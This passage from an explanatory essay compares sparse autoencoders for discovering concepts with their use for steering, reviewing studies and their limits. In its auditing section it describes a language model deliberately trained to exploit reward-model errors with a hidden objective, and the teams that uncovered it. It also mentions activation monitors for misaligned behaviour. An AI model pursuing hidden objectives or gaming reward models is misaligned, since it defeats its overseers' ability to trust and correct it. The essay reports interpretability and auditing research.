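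Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts, as opposed to acting on known ones. A concept is "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

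The well-known negative results all concern known concepts. Besides *AxBench*, Peng and colleagues discuss an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activation it came from, so it can only help a classifier by putting that information in a more convenient form.

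Their main positive example is a method for generating hypotheses, which works in three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict a measured outcome, such as how many readers clicked.
3. Have a language model describe the selected features, and treat each description as a hypothesis.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. It also did better than selecting coordinates of the original text vectors, so the dictionary itself made a difference. Few steering demonstrations have had such a range of baselines. Movva led this work and also co-led the position paper.

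The other main example concerns a language model's internal steps. The model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the model.

Discovery also tolerates imperfect features better than steering does. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome, even if the feature misses half the relevant headlines. They can also ignore features that don't suggest a useful hypothesis, whereas every failure counts in a steering benchmark. Part of the contrast between the positive and negative results may therefore come from who chooses the concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen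 had better results with steering when they could drop tags that had no good feature.

Peng and colleagues don't claim that the division is absolute. They cite work by Arad and colleagues and by Cywiński and Deja as evidence that sparse features are becoming more competitive on known concepts.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A harder test is whether features help people find something that others have deliberately hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For instance, the model learned that reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing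 its objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective, which they had not been told about. Their techniques included examining sparse features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, and it failed. Features therefore contributed to the discovery, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't establish that they needed features.

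### Features for whole replies

According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's researchers usually look for unexpected behaviour by starting with a transcript in which a model did something worrying. They find the features active in it and investigate those that look important, such as features for distress or awareness of being tested. Even a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of them "boring" ones for syntax or particular words.

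In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduced the number of feature strengths to look through by averaging the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model) and training the autoencoder to reconstruct that average. For a turn of 250 tokens with 128 features active on each, this gives 128 feature strengths instead of the 32,000 from an ordinary autoencoder. Averaging also cancels much of what varies from word to word and keeps what persists, such as topic and tone.

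Der and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it processed a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the chatbot stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The ordinary features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while one turn-averaged feature was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Few people would have thought to collect labelled examples of such answers. But the researchers chose this case by hand because the contrast was clear.

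Larger tests on 2,000 turns, with a language model as judge, found that ordinary features were better for telling texts apart, but turn-averaged features described each text more fully. When the judge had to pick the right text out of ten from a list of feature descriptions, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with ordinary features, ranked by their highest activation in the turn, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. When given a detailed summary of the turn and asked which list of features described it more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time.

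The second result depends on the judging set-up. In a separate check of four set-ups, the preference for turn-averaged features ranged from 50.6%, no better than chance, to 84.4%. The 50.6% result came from a set-up in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer, and they consider that set-up unreliable.

Der and colleagues added feature vectors to earlier turns and measured the effect on features in later ones, to check their estimates of how features influence one another. They did not use the features to steer the model's replies. That would be a natural next step, because a feature that describes a whole reply may be closer to what people want to change than one that detects a word. Labelled methods already average activations over whole replies to get vectors for traits such as a persona.

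### What the list leaves out

Searching a dictionary of features can reveal an unknown concept only if the dictionary has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

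Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This loss matters more for discovery than for steering, because clamping adds the reconstruction error back, while searching the features can't reveal a concept that is in the error. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. Another training run might also produce a different list of features, as Paulo and Belrose found.

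#### Labels from the strongest examples

Descriptions of features usually come from the texts that activate them most. Der and colleagues, for example, gave a language model each feature's top 25 examples. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, its description may be based on a tiny fraction of them.

A feature's weaker activations often don't match its description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the description). The strongest activations matched well, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges and monuments, and the transit feature on instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. The researchers suggest that the model may use weak activations for related ideas or for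 uncertainty, that the autoencoder may separate features poorly, or that the descriptions may be slightly wrong.

They reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is more reassuring to someone who clamps a feature at a high value than to someone reading a transcript, where many activations are weak. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment of finding that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

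Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the opposite error, where the concept is present but the feature does not activate. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in each language.

#### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from a trained model.

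This is possible because text itself has sparse structure. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into a different activation from "Wednesday", so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". A description based on activating texts may therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. This matters a great deal in an audit, which aims to learn about the model, but hardly at all for the hypotheses about headlines, which aim to learn about the texts. The structure of text is less able to explain abstract features, such as the one for errors in computer code, than features for single words. Steering also helps show that a feature reflects something the network learned, since no edit could make a random network write coherently about the Golden Gate Bridge.

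### Do discovery scores predict the effect of an edit?

To find which features matter for a behaviour, researchers often rank them by how closely their strengths follow that behaviour across many prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such a ranking need not predict the effect of editing a feature.

For example, suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers, and three prompts produce (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The output could be the first number, or it could be the first number minus five times the second. Both rules fit because the second number is always zero. But adding a feature with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 0.6 under the first rule and lowers it by 3.4 under the second. No statistic computed from the three prompts can therefore determine whether adding the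 feature raises or lowers the output.

The problem was severe in the experiments because Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. Eleven activations can differ along at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A large and varied collection of text would vary along more directions, so the proof would apply less often.

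A model's developers don't have to rely on such statistics, because they can compute gradients. For a fixed steering vector, the predicted effect per unit of strength is

a = the average of ∇F(h) · d

where F is the output of interest as a function of the activation h, and d is the feature's decoder vector. This is the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues used in 2017 to test concept activation vectors, with a decoder vector in place of a labelled one. Kim and colleagues counted how often it was positive, while Guo and colleagues average its value.

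They tested the prediction on four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed. A linear probe, fitted to the relation between a feature and the output across prompts, was correct in only 17–35%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the probe used only the last token of each prompt. It therefore predicts no change for a feature that is never active there, which can't count as a correct direction. Probes also overestimated the effects of steering, typically by a factor of more than 100 for the features with the largest probe coefficients.

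In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results are consistent with it. Switching off features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than switching off features chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

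A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so its predictions become less reliable as the steering strength grows. It also requires the researcher to name an output, such as the probability of "Turkish". Learning the dictionary requires no labels, but choosing features for their effect again requires the researcher to specify a target.

### Are discovery and steering separate benefits?

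Earlier methods for image generators chose directions by the changes they caused, so every direction they found changed something. Voynov and Babenko looked for directions whose effects on the image were easy to tell apart, and SeFa found the directions that most changed the output of the generator's first step. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to reconstruct activations, so its features are not guaranteed to have an effect when used for steering.

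A sparse autoencoder's feature dictionary can help researchers find concepts to steer, even if they steer with a different method. For example, they can pick a concept from the dictionary, have a language model write examples of it, and steer with the difference in means between those examples and text without the concept. *AxBench* in effect did this when it took its concepts from feature descriptions, and the vectors computed from labelled examples steered better on average than the features themselves.

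This route requires a feature description accurate enough to write examples from. If the description is wrong, the examples will be about a different concept, whereas the decoder vector can be used without any description. Steering with the feature also tests whether it affects the model's output in the way its description suggests. In the rhyming example, finding the "rabbit" feature suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, but it took an intervention to show that the feature influenced the next line.

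The two best-known groups working on these methods have moved away from trying to produce a complete list. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders after the negative results on known concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team's Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

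Anthropic's team, which trained the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. Anthropic's production monitors now include tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary text, though the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

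These priorities favour discovery over steering, since an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real computer system can't label the cause in advance. But they can be met without sparse autoencoders. A tool that describes an activation in words also reveals concepts that nobody specified, without anyone having to search through 12 million features.
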